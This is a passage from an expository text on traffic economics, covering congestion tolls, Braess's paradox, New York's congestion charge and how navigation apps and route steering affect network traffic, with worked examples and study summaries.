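If all drivers value time equally, we can measure tolls in minutes. A toll of 10 minutes is the amount of money they would pay to save 10 minutes, and each driver picks the route with the lowest total of time and tolls. At the optimal loads, that total equals the route's marginal cost. The routes in use at the optimum have the lowest marginal cost, so no driver can gain by switching, and the tolls make the optimum an equilibrium.

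On the three roads that take 10 + a/100, 20 + b/200 and 30 minutes, with 2,500 drivers, the tolls are as follows.

| Road | Drivers at the optimum | Minutes | Toll in minutes | Time and toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Second | 1,000 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Detour | 500 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

At the optimum in Braess's network with 4,000 drivers, 500 use the link and 2,250 use each short road. A short road then takes 22.5 minutes, and its toll is equivalent to another 22.5 minutes. An old route takes 22.5 + 45 minutes of driving and has one toll, for a total of 90 minutes. The route over the link takes 45 minutes of driving and has two tolls, so its total is also 90 minutes.

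### Who gains

The tolls on the three roads cut total travel time by 2,500 minutes, but they leave every driver worse off until the revenue is spent. Each driver's travel time and toll now add up to the equivalent of 30 minutes, compared with 25 before the tolls.

The revenue is worth 15,000 minutes, or 6 per driver. If the authorities refund it in equal shares, everyone's net cost is 24 minutes, a minute less than before the tolls. The refund must not depend on which road a driver takes, or it would cancel the toll. If the authorities spend the money instead, drivers gain only if the spending is worth more than 5 minutes to them for every 6 they pay, so wasting a fifth of the revenue would leave them worse off than with no tolls.

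Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, study the case in which drivers get nothing back. This may be because refunds are impractical, or because the "toll" is a deliberate delay that nobody can refund. They add tolls to travel time and look for the lowest total, assuming a single origin and destination. If travel times rise in straight lines, marginal-cost tolls never reduce this total:

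1. With the tolls in place, drivers bear the same cost as they would at the equilibrium of a network whose roads take 2ax + b minutes instead of ax + b.
2. As in Roughgarden and Tardos's proof of the 4/3 limit, half as many drivers on that steeper network would bear the same cost as all the drivers did without tolls. In the example, 1,250 drivers would split 750 to 500 between the first two roads, at a cost of 25.
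3. Bringing back the other half of the drivers cannot lower the cost. In the example it rises from 25 to 30.

The proof also works if every road takes ax^p + b minutes with the same power p, so it covers the Bureau of Public Roads curve with its usual constants.

### Tolls compared with closures

Other tolls can do better than marginal-cost tolls when the payments count as a loss. The table compares four policies for Braess's network with 4,000 drivers.

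| Policy | Drivers on the link | Average minutes of driving | Average time and toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tolls | 4,000 | 80 | 80 |
| 22.5 on each short road | 500 | 64.7 | 90 |
| 22.5 on the link only | 500 | 64.7 | 67.5 |
| At least 25 on the link | 0 | 65 | 65 |

A toll on the link alone produces the same traffic as the marginal-cost tolls, but only 500 drivers pay it. A slightly higher toll is better still because nobody pays it: every driver avoids the link, just as if it were closed.

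Cole and colleagues prove that in any network with straight-line curves and one origin and destination, no set of tolls beats closing the right roads if tolls count as a cost.

The result fails for other curves, because a toll can reduce the traffic on a road without emptying it. A version of one of the paper's examples uses Braess's network with 4,000 drivers and an instant link. Each short road takes no time with up to 3,000 drivers but 30 minutes with 4,000. Each long road takes 30 minutes with up to 1,000 drivers and 60 with 2,000 or more. Without tolls, everyone uses the link and needs 60 minutes. With the link closed, 2,000 drivers take each long road and again need 60 minutes. A toll worth 30 minutes on the link leaves 2,000 drivers there and puts 1,000 on each old route, so each driver's travel time and toll add up to 30 minutes.

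### Drivers who value time differently

A planner who wants 500 of Pigou's 1,000 drivers on each road needs a toll on the narrow road that exactly half of them will pay to save 30 minutes. Suppose half the drivers value an hour at $60 and the other half at $10. Saving 30 minutes is worth $30 to the first half and $5 to the second, so any toll from $5 to $30 produces the optimal split.

With a $5 toll, nobody loses, even without a refund. Drivers with the higher value of time each gain $25, and the others still need an hour on the wide road. With a $30 toll, only the authority that collects it gains.

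*Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) proves that one toll per road, the same for every driver, can produce the optimum on any network with a single origin and destination, as long as every driver cares at least a little about money. Earlier methods required charging different people different amounts for the same road. If there are finitely many types of driver and the travel-time curves are convex, a computer can find such tolls efficiently and pick the set that costs drivers least.

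But the lowest workable tolls may still be very high. Suppose all drivers value time equally and Pigou's narrow road has a travel-time curve of degree 100. At the optimum, driving it takes about 36 seconds, so only a toll worth more than 59 minutes of travel time keeps the other drivers off it.

### When the planner misjudges demand

A planner who expects 1,500 drivers on the three roads would set marginal-cost tolls worth 8.3, 3.3 and 0 minutes. If 2,500 turn up, these tolls are too low to move anyone to the detour. The average trip then takes 24.3 minutes, so the tolls achieve two thirds of the possible saving.

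Tolls of 10, 5 and 0 would have been right for any number of drivers. On each road, the toll plus half the driving time on an empty road comes to 15 minutes. A driver's time and toll therefore add up to

ax + b + (15 − b/2) = ½(2ax + b) + 15,

which is half the road's marginal cost plus a constant. Drivers who compare these totals are comparing marginal costs, whatever the load. For parallel roads that follow the Bureau's curve with a common power of 4, the same method works with four fifths of the empty driving time in place of half.

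Such tolls lead people to choose the right road, but not to decide correctly whether to travel. With 500 drivers, everyone takes the first road. Each driver delays the others by a total of 5 minutes but pays a toll equivalent to 10 minutes. The excess would keep some people at home even though their trips are worth more than the delay they cause.

The planner can also make the charge depend on the load. Before knowing the demand, the planner sets a rule, called a coordination mechanism, that raises the cost of using roads. On Pigou's two roads, the planner could announce that the narrow road will cost everyone on it the equivalent of 60 minutes as soon as more than 500 people use it. Five hundred drivers then use each road, and nobody pays the charge. As with any capacity threshold, this depends on the load staying steady, because drivers who keep switching roads will often trigger the charge.

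Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, use a demand forecast to place such thresholds. Like Cole and colleagues, they count the added costs as a loss. When travel-time curves are polynomials of degree d, the planner picks a number β between 1 and d + 1, choosing a higher β the more they trust the forecast. If the forecast is exactly right, at least one equilibrium costs no more than (d + 1)/β times the original optimum. However wrong the forecast is, at least one equilibrium costs no more than β(d + 1) times that optimum.

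For straight lines and full trust in the forecast, these limits are 1 and 4. With negligibly small drivers, doing nothing guarantees 4/3 whether the forecast is right or wrong, so the mechanism improves the guarantee if the forecast is right and worsens it if the forecast is wrong. The risk is greater with steeper curves, since traffic may also settle in a worse equilibrium than the one the guarantee covers. For curves of degree 4 and full trust, the limit on the worst equilibrium is 5^5, or 3,125, times the optimum, compared with 2.15 times without the mechanism.

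Christodoulou and colleagues also prove that some of this risk is unavoidable. Suppose a network has several origins and destinations, and each driver is a negligible share of the traffic. If a mechanism produces the optimum when the forecast is exact, any forecasting error reduces its guarantee to no better than the original price of anarchy. They obtain a better result for networks with a single origin and destination. A city has thousands of origins and destinations and never has an exact forecast, so its planners should not aim for a mechanism that produces the optimum when the forecast is exact.

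### How an entry charge differs from road tolls

Real congestion charges are much cruder than any of these tolls. New York's, which began on 5 January 2025, charges drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. Car drivers pay $9 once a day at peak times, from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. at weekends, and 75% less at other times. A driver who parks just inside the boundary pays the same as one who circles all day. The charge gives drivers a reason not to enter, or to enter at night, but no reason to prefer one street in the zone to another. Unlike Vickrey's bottleneck toll, it does not rise and fall over the rush hour.

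*Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing* (Ostrovsky and Yang, 2025) explains why exact tolls are impractical. The delay a vehicle causes varies with the street, the hour, the weather and nearby accidents, so drivers would face a huge, changing list of prices. Charging those prices would require tracking every car. New York State law also forbids charging a passenger vehicle more than once a day for entering the congestion zone.

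A toll on only part of a network can push traffic onto the rest. Suppose the planner charges the correct toll of 10 minutes on the first of the three roads and leaves the others free. The first road's load falls to 833, but the other 1,667 drivers all take the second. The average trip takes 25 minutes, the same as with no toll.

If only the first road has a toll, the best toll is 5 minutes, which brings the average down to 24.3. Each driver on that road then delays the others by 11.7 minutes, more than twice the toll. Tarduno (2022), in *For Whom the Bridge Tolls*, estimates the best charges for proposed zones in three US cities and also finds that they are lower than the harm a trip causes, because some traffic moves to unpriced roads and times.

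### What happened in New York

Before the charge began, the transit authority's environmental study predicted that traffic would divert around Manhattan, and Columbia Business School listed the Bronx, Staten Island, Nassau County and Bergen County among the places that might suffer.

The most detailed evaluation finds little sign of that. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data to measure speeds across the metropolitan area. They used speeds in other large US cities to estimate how fast traffic would have been without the charge. In a 2025 draft, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, the comparison cities were Philadelphia, Chicago, Boston, Atlanta and Baltimore.

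| Roads or trips | Estimated change in speed |
|---|---|
| Roads inside the zone | +11% |
| Outside roads where at least 80% of drivers also cross the zone | +6.4% |
| Outside highways and main roads where at most 20% do | +1% to +1.5% |
| Trips into the zone | +3.7% |
| Trips within the zone | +4% |
| Trips out of the zone | +6.2% |
| Trips entirely outside the zone | +0.4% to +1.9% |

Roads outside the zone got faster because many drivers bound for Manhattan had been using them, and some of those drivers gave up the trip. In the three-road example, everyone still has to travel, so a toll on one road can only move traffic to the others.

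The gain inside the zone was 15% in the first four months and about 10% afterwards. Cook and colleagues think that drivers returned once they learned that the streets were quicker. When a road is widened, returning drivers can cancel the whole gain. With a charge, drivers return only if the trip is worth more to them than the time and the charge together, so some of the gain lasts.

*Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* instead compares changes in traffic and ambulance journeys just inside the 60th Street boundary with changes just outside it, using about 1.6 million emergency incidents. Passenger traffic near the boundary fell by roughly 21%, and ambulance travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5% to 6%, with little sign of displacement to adjacent areas. If streets just outside the zone also got faster, as Cook and colleagues found, this comparison would understate the benefit.

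SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that simpler measures moved in opposite directions, with the city's indicator based on yellow taxis falling and the state's before-and-after figures rising. Before-and-after figures also reflect everything else that changed in the meantime, so the studies with comparison groups are better evidence of the charge's effect.

The air quality results also conflict. Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on fine particles. Columbia Climate School's *Study Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026) reports that fine particles in the zone fell by about 13% beyond what weather and regional trends would predict, and that about 11% fewer vehicles entered. The city's health department found only minor changes. But it also found no increase in pollution near major highways outside the zone, such as the Cross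 Bronx Expressway, where planners had expected one (Warren, *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*, 2026).

### Who pays and who benefits

Most of the time saved goes to drivers who don't pay the toll. In the 2025 draft, cars made 274,000 tolled trips a day, with an average charge of $7.90 and a saving of 2.8 minutes per trip. Another 27.3 million car trips a day were untolled and about 12 seconds shorter each, which together accounted for seven eighths of all the time saved.

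A later version, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, estimates that drivers entering the zone gain only if they value their time at more than $153 an hour. For all drivers together, the break-even value is at most $21. If time is worth $40 an hour, drivers as a group gain at least $14.3 million a week, before counting any benefit from the toll revenue.

The estimate of the overall gain therefore depends on measuring very small changes. If traffic in the control cities had slowed by an extra 1% for unrelated reasons, much of the estimated benefit outside the zone might not be real. However, the speed gains were larger on roads where more drivers were heading for the zone, which a general difference between cities would not explain.

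Ostrovsky and Yang object to how the charge treats different vehicles. A commuter who drives in and out pays $4.50 per trip, while a taxi passenger pays $0.75 and a ride-hailing passenger $1.50. A delivery van can enter before 5 a.m. at the night rate and drive around the zone all day. Private cars make up only about a third of the traffic in the zone, so Ostrovsky and Yang expected the charge to reduce congestion only slightly. They propose keeping the daily charge for private cars and charging taxis, ride-hailing cars and delivery vehicles by the trip or the mile.

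The 11% rise in speeds inside the zone suggests they were too pessimistic about the effect on traffic. Their complaint about fairness is still valid, since the charges remain far out of proportion to the congestion each vehicle causes.

The revenue goes to public transport and is helping to pay for a $1.9 billion subway upgrade, as Knapp (2026) reports in *Work begins on $1.9 billion NYC subway upgrade*. This partly refunds drivers who switch to the subway, but mostly not those who keep driving. That gives some substance to suburban congressman Mike Lawler's complaint that the charge is a "cash grab", which Komanoff (2026) disputes in *Rep. Lawler Calls Congestion Pricing 'A Cash Grab'*. But Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* notes that the legal pledge to spend the money on transit won the full support of transit advocates, while the promise of faster trips did not win over motorists'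 groups.

The federal government tried to revoke its approval of New York's congestion charge, and a judge ruled the attempt unlawful. In November 2026, the government offered other cities $100 million in grants for measures that include similar charges (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*). Its lawsuit against New York's charge was still before a judge at the end of that month (Meyer and Colon, 2026, *MTA Lawyer To Judge*).

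## Steering part of the traffic with route guidance

Tolls change traffic by making some roads more expensive, but a navigation app can change it without charging anyone, because many drivers take the route it recommends. The app can't force people onto much slower roads, but if drivers accept routes slightly slower than the quickest, the time saved can be far larger than the delay to each of them.

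### Ten pairs of roads in a row

*How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) shows this with a chain of Pigou's two-road networks. Suppose 1,000 drivers pass through ten pairs of roads in a row. In each pair, the wide road always takes 6 minutes and the narrow one takes 6·x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it. At equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road in every pair, and the whole trip takes 60 minutes.

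Now an app divides the drivers into ten groups of 100. The first group takes the wide road in the first pair and the narrow road everywhere else, the second group takes the wide road in the second pair, and so on. Each narrow road then carries 900 drivers and takes 5.4 minutes. Everybody's trip takes 9 × 5.4 + 6 = 54.6 minutes, 9% less than before. A driver who ignored the app and kept to the narrow roads would need 54 minutes, so following the advice adds 36 seconds, or about 1%, to the trip.

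Getting the same average on Pigou's original pair would require 100 drivers to accept 60 minutes on the wide road, 11% longer than the 54 minutes the other 900 would need. In the chain, each driver takes the slower road at one pair and the faster road at the other nine. The arrangement still works only if drivers don't mind losing 36 seconds. If they all start to mind, the trip takes everyone 60 minutes again.

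### How far total travel time can move

A traffic pattern is an ε-approximate equilibrium if no driver's route takes more than 1 + ε times as long as the quickest route available at the current loads. All exact equilibria of a nonatomic network have the same total travel time, but approximate equilibria can have a higher or lower total.

Cheng and Jiang work out how far the total travel time can rise or fall when the travel-time curves are polynomials of degree d. In general networks, a small ε can change the total by a fraction of up to about √(dε) in either direction, regardless of the network's size. In series-parallel networks with one origin and destination, the total can fall by a fraction of at most about hε, where h is the largest number of roads on any route. An earlier result by Kleer and Schäfer limits the rise in these networks to ε. The exact limits for straight-line curves are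 as follows.

| Slower routes that drivers accept | Largest fall, any network | Largest rise, any network | Largest fall, series-parallel, h = 3 | Largest rise, series-parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6% | 11% | 2.8% | 1% |
| 5% | 16% | 28% | 11% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 43% | 18% | 10% |

The chain of ten is also series-parallel, but each of its routes has ten roads. It saves 9%, the most that any network with straight-line curves can save at that tolerance. A lower tolerance would reduce this maximum.

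When the travel time on each road is a straight-line function of its load, the square root follows from a short argument. Let x be the loads at equilibrium and y the loads when drivers follow the app, and let E and F be the respective total travel times.

1. Because x is an equilibrium, E ≤ Σ y·t(x). Because no route under the app is more than 1 + ε times as slow as the quickest, F ≤ (1 + ε)·Σ x·t(y). Adding the two and rearranging gives Σ (x − y)·(t(x) − t(y)) ≤ ε·Σ x·t(y).
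2. With travel times of the form ax + b, the left side is Σ a(x − y)². The tolerance therefore limits the squares of the changes in load.
3. Let T = Σ x·(t(x) − t(y)) = Σ ax(x − y). This is the time drivers would save if they kept their old routes but enjoyed the new travel times. If T is positive, the right side in step 1 is at most εE. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, T² is at most Σ ax² times Σ a(x − y)², hence at most E·εE, and T ≤ √ε·E.
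4. At the new travel times, the app's routes take at least as long in total as the old ones would. So F ≥ E − T ≥ (1 − √ε)·E.

If drivers tolerate slower routes, a service with the wrong aim or the wrong data could also do harm. In Braess's network with 9,000 drivers, nobody uses the link at equilibrium and every trip takes 90 minutes. If an app sent all the drivers over the link, their trips would take 180 minutes, while a driver who switched to either old route would need 135. Drivers who accept routes a third slower than the quickest could thus end up with trips twice as long as at equilibrium, which is exactly the limit for that tolerance.

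All these figures are extremes from specially built networks. In a real city, the saving can't exceed the gap between the equilibrium and the optimum, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at only 1% to 4% for whole networks.

### When a planner controls some of the drivers

In Stackelberg routing, a planner chooses the routes for a share β of the traffic, such as a fleet of driverless taxis, and the other drivers then take the routes that are quickest for them. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first. The planner has to anticipate how the other drivers will react, because they will fill any quick road left free.

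For parallel roads, Roughgarden proposed a strategy called "largest latency first". The planner computes the optimum, then assigns the controlled drivers to roads from slowest to fastest at that optimum, filling each road to its optimal load until the drivers run out. The results below are for 2,500 drivers on the three roads that take 10 + a/100, 20 + b/200 and 30 minutes.

| Drivers under control | Where the planner sends them | Average minutes, all drivers |
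|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25 |
| 500 | 500 to the detour | 24.67 |
| 1,167 | 500 to the detour, 667 to the second road | 24.67 |
| 1,500 | 500 to the detour, 1,000 to the second road | 24 |

Controlling 1,167 drivers is no better than controlling 500, because selfish drivers would put 667 cars on the second road anyway, and the planner's additional cars only replace them. Beyond 1,167, each additional driver the planner sends to the second road reduces congestion on the first, and the planner reaches the optimum by controlling 60% of the traffic. The choice of roads also matters. If the planner spread 500 drivers over all three roads in the optimal proportions, only 100 would take the detour, and the average would be 24.88 minutes.

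Roughgarden proved that with this strategy, total travel time on parallel roads is at most 1/β times the optimum, whatever the travel-time curves. The proof is easiest when the controlled drivers exactly fill one or more roads:

1. The remaining drivers are just enough to bring the remaining roads to their optimal loads, and those roads are no slower at the optimum than the filled ones. No selfish driver therefore gains by joining a filled road.
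2. Let L be the time each selfish driver needs. Every controlled driver needs at least L, since otherwise selfish drivers would join them.
3. The controlled drivers spend exactly as long as they would at the optimum. Call their combined time P. With N drivers in all, P ≥ βNL.
4. The selfish drivers spend (1 − β)NL, which is at most P(1 − β)/β. The total is therefore at most P/β, and P is no more than the optimal total.

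For straight-line curves the limit is 4/(3 + β), which falls from 4/3 with no control to 1 with full control. A planner who controls a tenth of the traffic lowers the limit only from 1.33 to 1.29, although a particular network may gain more. This guarantee does not hold for networks in general. In 2008, Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer constructed networks where the ratio grows with the size of the network under every possible strategy.

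### The Google Maps experiment

A widely used navigation app can reach more drivers than a taxi fleet, though it can only advise them. In 2026 *Nature Cities* published an experiment in which Google Maps steered some of its users in ten large US cities, including Los Angeles, Chicago and Atlanta. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the design. The researchers picked about 100 regularly congested stretches of road in each city. On treatment days, the app penalised routes through those stretches, so it favoured alternatives that took about as long and used similar types of road. On control days, it worked as usual. Treatment and control days alternated for six months, and the change altered the recommended route for under 2% of observed trips.

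If the researchers had run an ordinary randomised trial, steering a random half of the drivers each day, the other half would have used the same less congested roads, and comparing the two halves would have missed most of the benefit. Switching the whole city at once avoids this problem.

| Roads | Median change on treatment days |
|---|---|
| Targeted stretches, speed | about +2% |
| Targeted stretches, fuel consumption | −0.5% to −1.0% |
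| All affected stretches, speed | about +0.35% |
| All affected stretches, speed at peak times | +0.5% |

The third row matters most because the affected stretches include the ones that received the diverted traffic. If only the targeted roads had improved, the delay might just have moved elsewhere. In Atlanta, the app shifted cars from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, each of which took a little more traffic.

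Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes a report by the news site SFGate, says travel times fell by 0.7%, or about 13 seconds on a half-hour trip. In cities such as Los Angeles, speeds on the highways the researchers targeted rose by about 4.6%. Michael Manville, an urban planner at UCLA who took no part in the study, told SFGate that diverting a few vehicles makes a noticeable difference when a road is close to a long delay, which is what one would expect near a capacity threshold.

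Arora and Kreidieh call the improvements statistically significant, but they give medians without intervals and describe the estimates for all affected roads as more diffuse. An effect of 0.35% is tiny compared with normal day-to-day variation in traffic. To detect it, they combined data from all cities and hours in a single statistical model, in which each city's estimate draws on the others. The average across cities is therefore easier to trust than the figure for any one city.

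Both engineers work for Google, which ran the experiment on its own product and has an interest in showing that its app benefits cities. One co-author, Alexandre Bayen, directs a research centre at UC Berkeley, but nobody outside the company could repeat the test without its help. Arora and Kreidieh mention potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per city per year, whereas SFGate reported about 1,000 tons a year, equivalent to the emissions of about 200 vehicles.

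Bayen warned that a larger intervention could undo its own gains, because people would drive more if roads became noticeably faster. The experiment could hardly have detected this effect, because days with better traffic alternated with ordinary ones and drivers never had a lasting improvement to respond to.

### Whether drivers should have a say

Smith (2026) objected that drivers had not agreed to take slower routes, in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, an article on the conservative site RedState. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the drivers or the city authorities. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) believe that large experiments on the road would require drivers' explicit consent.

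Drivers generally expect a navigation app to look for the best route for them, and they can't object to a detour they don't know about. This is a concern even though the alternatives took about as long as the usual routes and the diverted drivers also benefited from the faster traffic. A toll at least shows drivers the price and lets them choose. An app could do something similar by showing both routes with their travel times and asking drivers to take the slightly slower one. Fewer people would probably agree to the detour, but the experiment needed to divert under 2% of trips.

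### What ordinary navigation does to traffic

Without such changes, a navigation app helps each driver find a quick route, which moves traffic towards equilibrium. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) estimated the benefit by simulating traffic in Salt Lake City. Drivers guided by the simulated app saved 6.5% of their travel time on average, and those whose route changed saved 12.5%. The simulation used traffic from a day in December 2020, when the pandemic had reduced congestion.

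These figures measure only the guided drivers' gains. Arora and colleagues did not report whether trips became faster or slower for the other drivers, who kept their original routes. Either is possible on a road where every car delays those behind it.

Cornacchia and colleagues simulated the morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of drivers who follow a navigation service from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The recommended routes came from real services, including Google Maps, TomTom and Bing Maps. The other drivers took the route that was quickest after the simulation multiplied each road's travel time by a random number between 1 and 5.

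| City | Fall in the number of road segments used, full adoption | Carbon dioxide emissions in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12% to 14% | Lowest at 70% to 80% adoption |
| Milan | 4% to 7% | 19% to 22% lower at full adoption with Google Maps or TomTom |
| Rome | 10% to 14% | Lowest at 20% to 70% adoption, depending on the service |

In Rome, four of the six services eventually pushed emissions 0.5% to 9.1% above the level with no navigation. TomTom's "eco" setting, which also considers fuel, showed the same general pattern. Drivers' most economical routes are much alike, so the drivers end up on the same roads. In Florence, the share of emissions on major roads rose from 18% to 36%.

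Concentrating traffic is not necessarily harmful by itself. When Cornacchia and colleagues sent a single stream of traffic across an artificial grid, emissions kept falling as drivers converged on fewer roads. The reductions levelled off only when two streams crossed in the middle and obstructed each other.

Two assumptions affect how far we can trust the city results. The first is that unguided drivers may believe a road is five times as slow as it is. Such drivers scatter widely, which enlarges the contrast with guided drivers, although the results were similar with less and with more distortion. The second is that the services recommended routes for typical traffic and did not respond to jams their own users caused. A live service would detect such a jam and send later drivers elsewhere, but it might send too many, and Cornacchia and colleagues expect such feedback to make matters worse.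 AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* cites a 2018 UC Berkeley study in which new jams could form on both the main road and the alternatives once just 20% of drivers followed their apps. The language-model agents that all received the same warning show how badly things can go when advice makes everyone respond the same way.

### When knowing more makes the trip longer

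Navigation apps also show people roads they had never considered. Suppose only some of the 4,000 drivers in Braess's network know that the link exists, and all who know about it take it.

| Drivers who know the link | Their minutes | Everyone else's minutes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
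| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

Traffic is optimal when 500 drivers know about the link. When 3,000 know, their trip takes 70 minutes, up from 65 before anyone knew. Each of them still saves time by using the link, since an old route would now take 80 minutes.

*Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016) uses that term for cases in which extra information makes the drivers who receive it worse off. The paper proves that such cases can't occur if the network consists of one or more parts joined end to end, and every route through a part includes a road that no other route through that part uses. On every other network, some travel-time curves produce the paradox. Those networks include some series-parallel ones, even though series-parallel networks are safe from the ordinary Braess's paradox. The worst-case loss is no higher when drivers know only some of the roads, because the bounds on the price of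 anarchy still hold.

Drivers may also know that a road exists but be unsure how good it is. *The benefit of ignorance for traffic through a random congestible network* (Saray, Pozderac and colleagues, 2025) models this on a large grid that mixes two kinds of road at random. A slow road always takes 1 unit of time, and a fast one takes x when it carries a share x of the traffic. Drivers can't fully tell them apart, so they judge each road by a weighted average of its true travel time and the time the other kind would take. The other kind gets a weight of α/2, where α runs from 0 for perfect knowledge to 1 for complete ignorance.

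On Pigou's two roads, a share α/2 of the drivers then takes the wide road. With α = 0.2, that is 100 drivers out of 1,000, and the average trip falls from 60 minutes to 54.6. With complete ignorance, half the drivers take each road, which is the optimum.

On the large grid, a little ignorance never makes traffic worse, and the best level is α = 2/3. At that level, drivers perceive a travel time of (2x + 1)/3 on a fast road and (2 + x)/3 on a slow one. The marginal costs of these roads are 2x and 1. Adding 1 to each marginal cost and dividing by 3 gives the perceived times, except for the x/3 on slow roads, which matters little because they carry little traffic. Every route across the grid has the same number of roads, so the added constant doesn't affect anyone's choice. Drivers who misjudge the roads to this degree therefore behave almost as if they were paying marginal-cost tolls. Google's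 engineers likewise overstated travel times on busy roads, but in the app's calculations rather than in drivers' perceptions.

The benefit is modest, reaching about 5% when there are just enough fast roads to cross the grid on them alone, and 14% with the steep curves that engineers use for real traffic. In very large grids with straight-line curves, it disappears for almost any other mix of roads. Complete ignorance does harm on the grid, unlike on Pigou's pair, because drivers then spread evenly over all roads. Where fast routes run all the way across, Saray and colleagues find that the resulting loss grows in proportion to the size of the grid.
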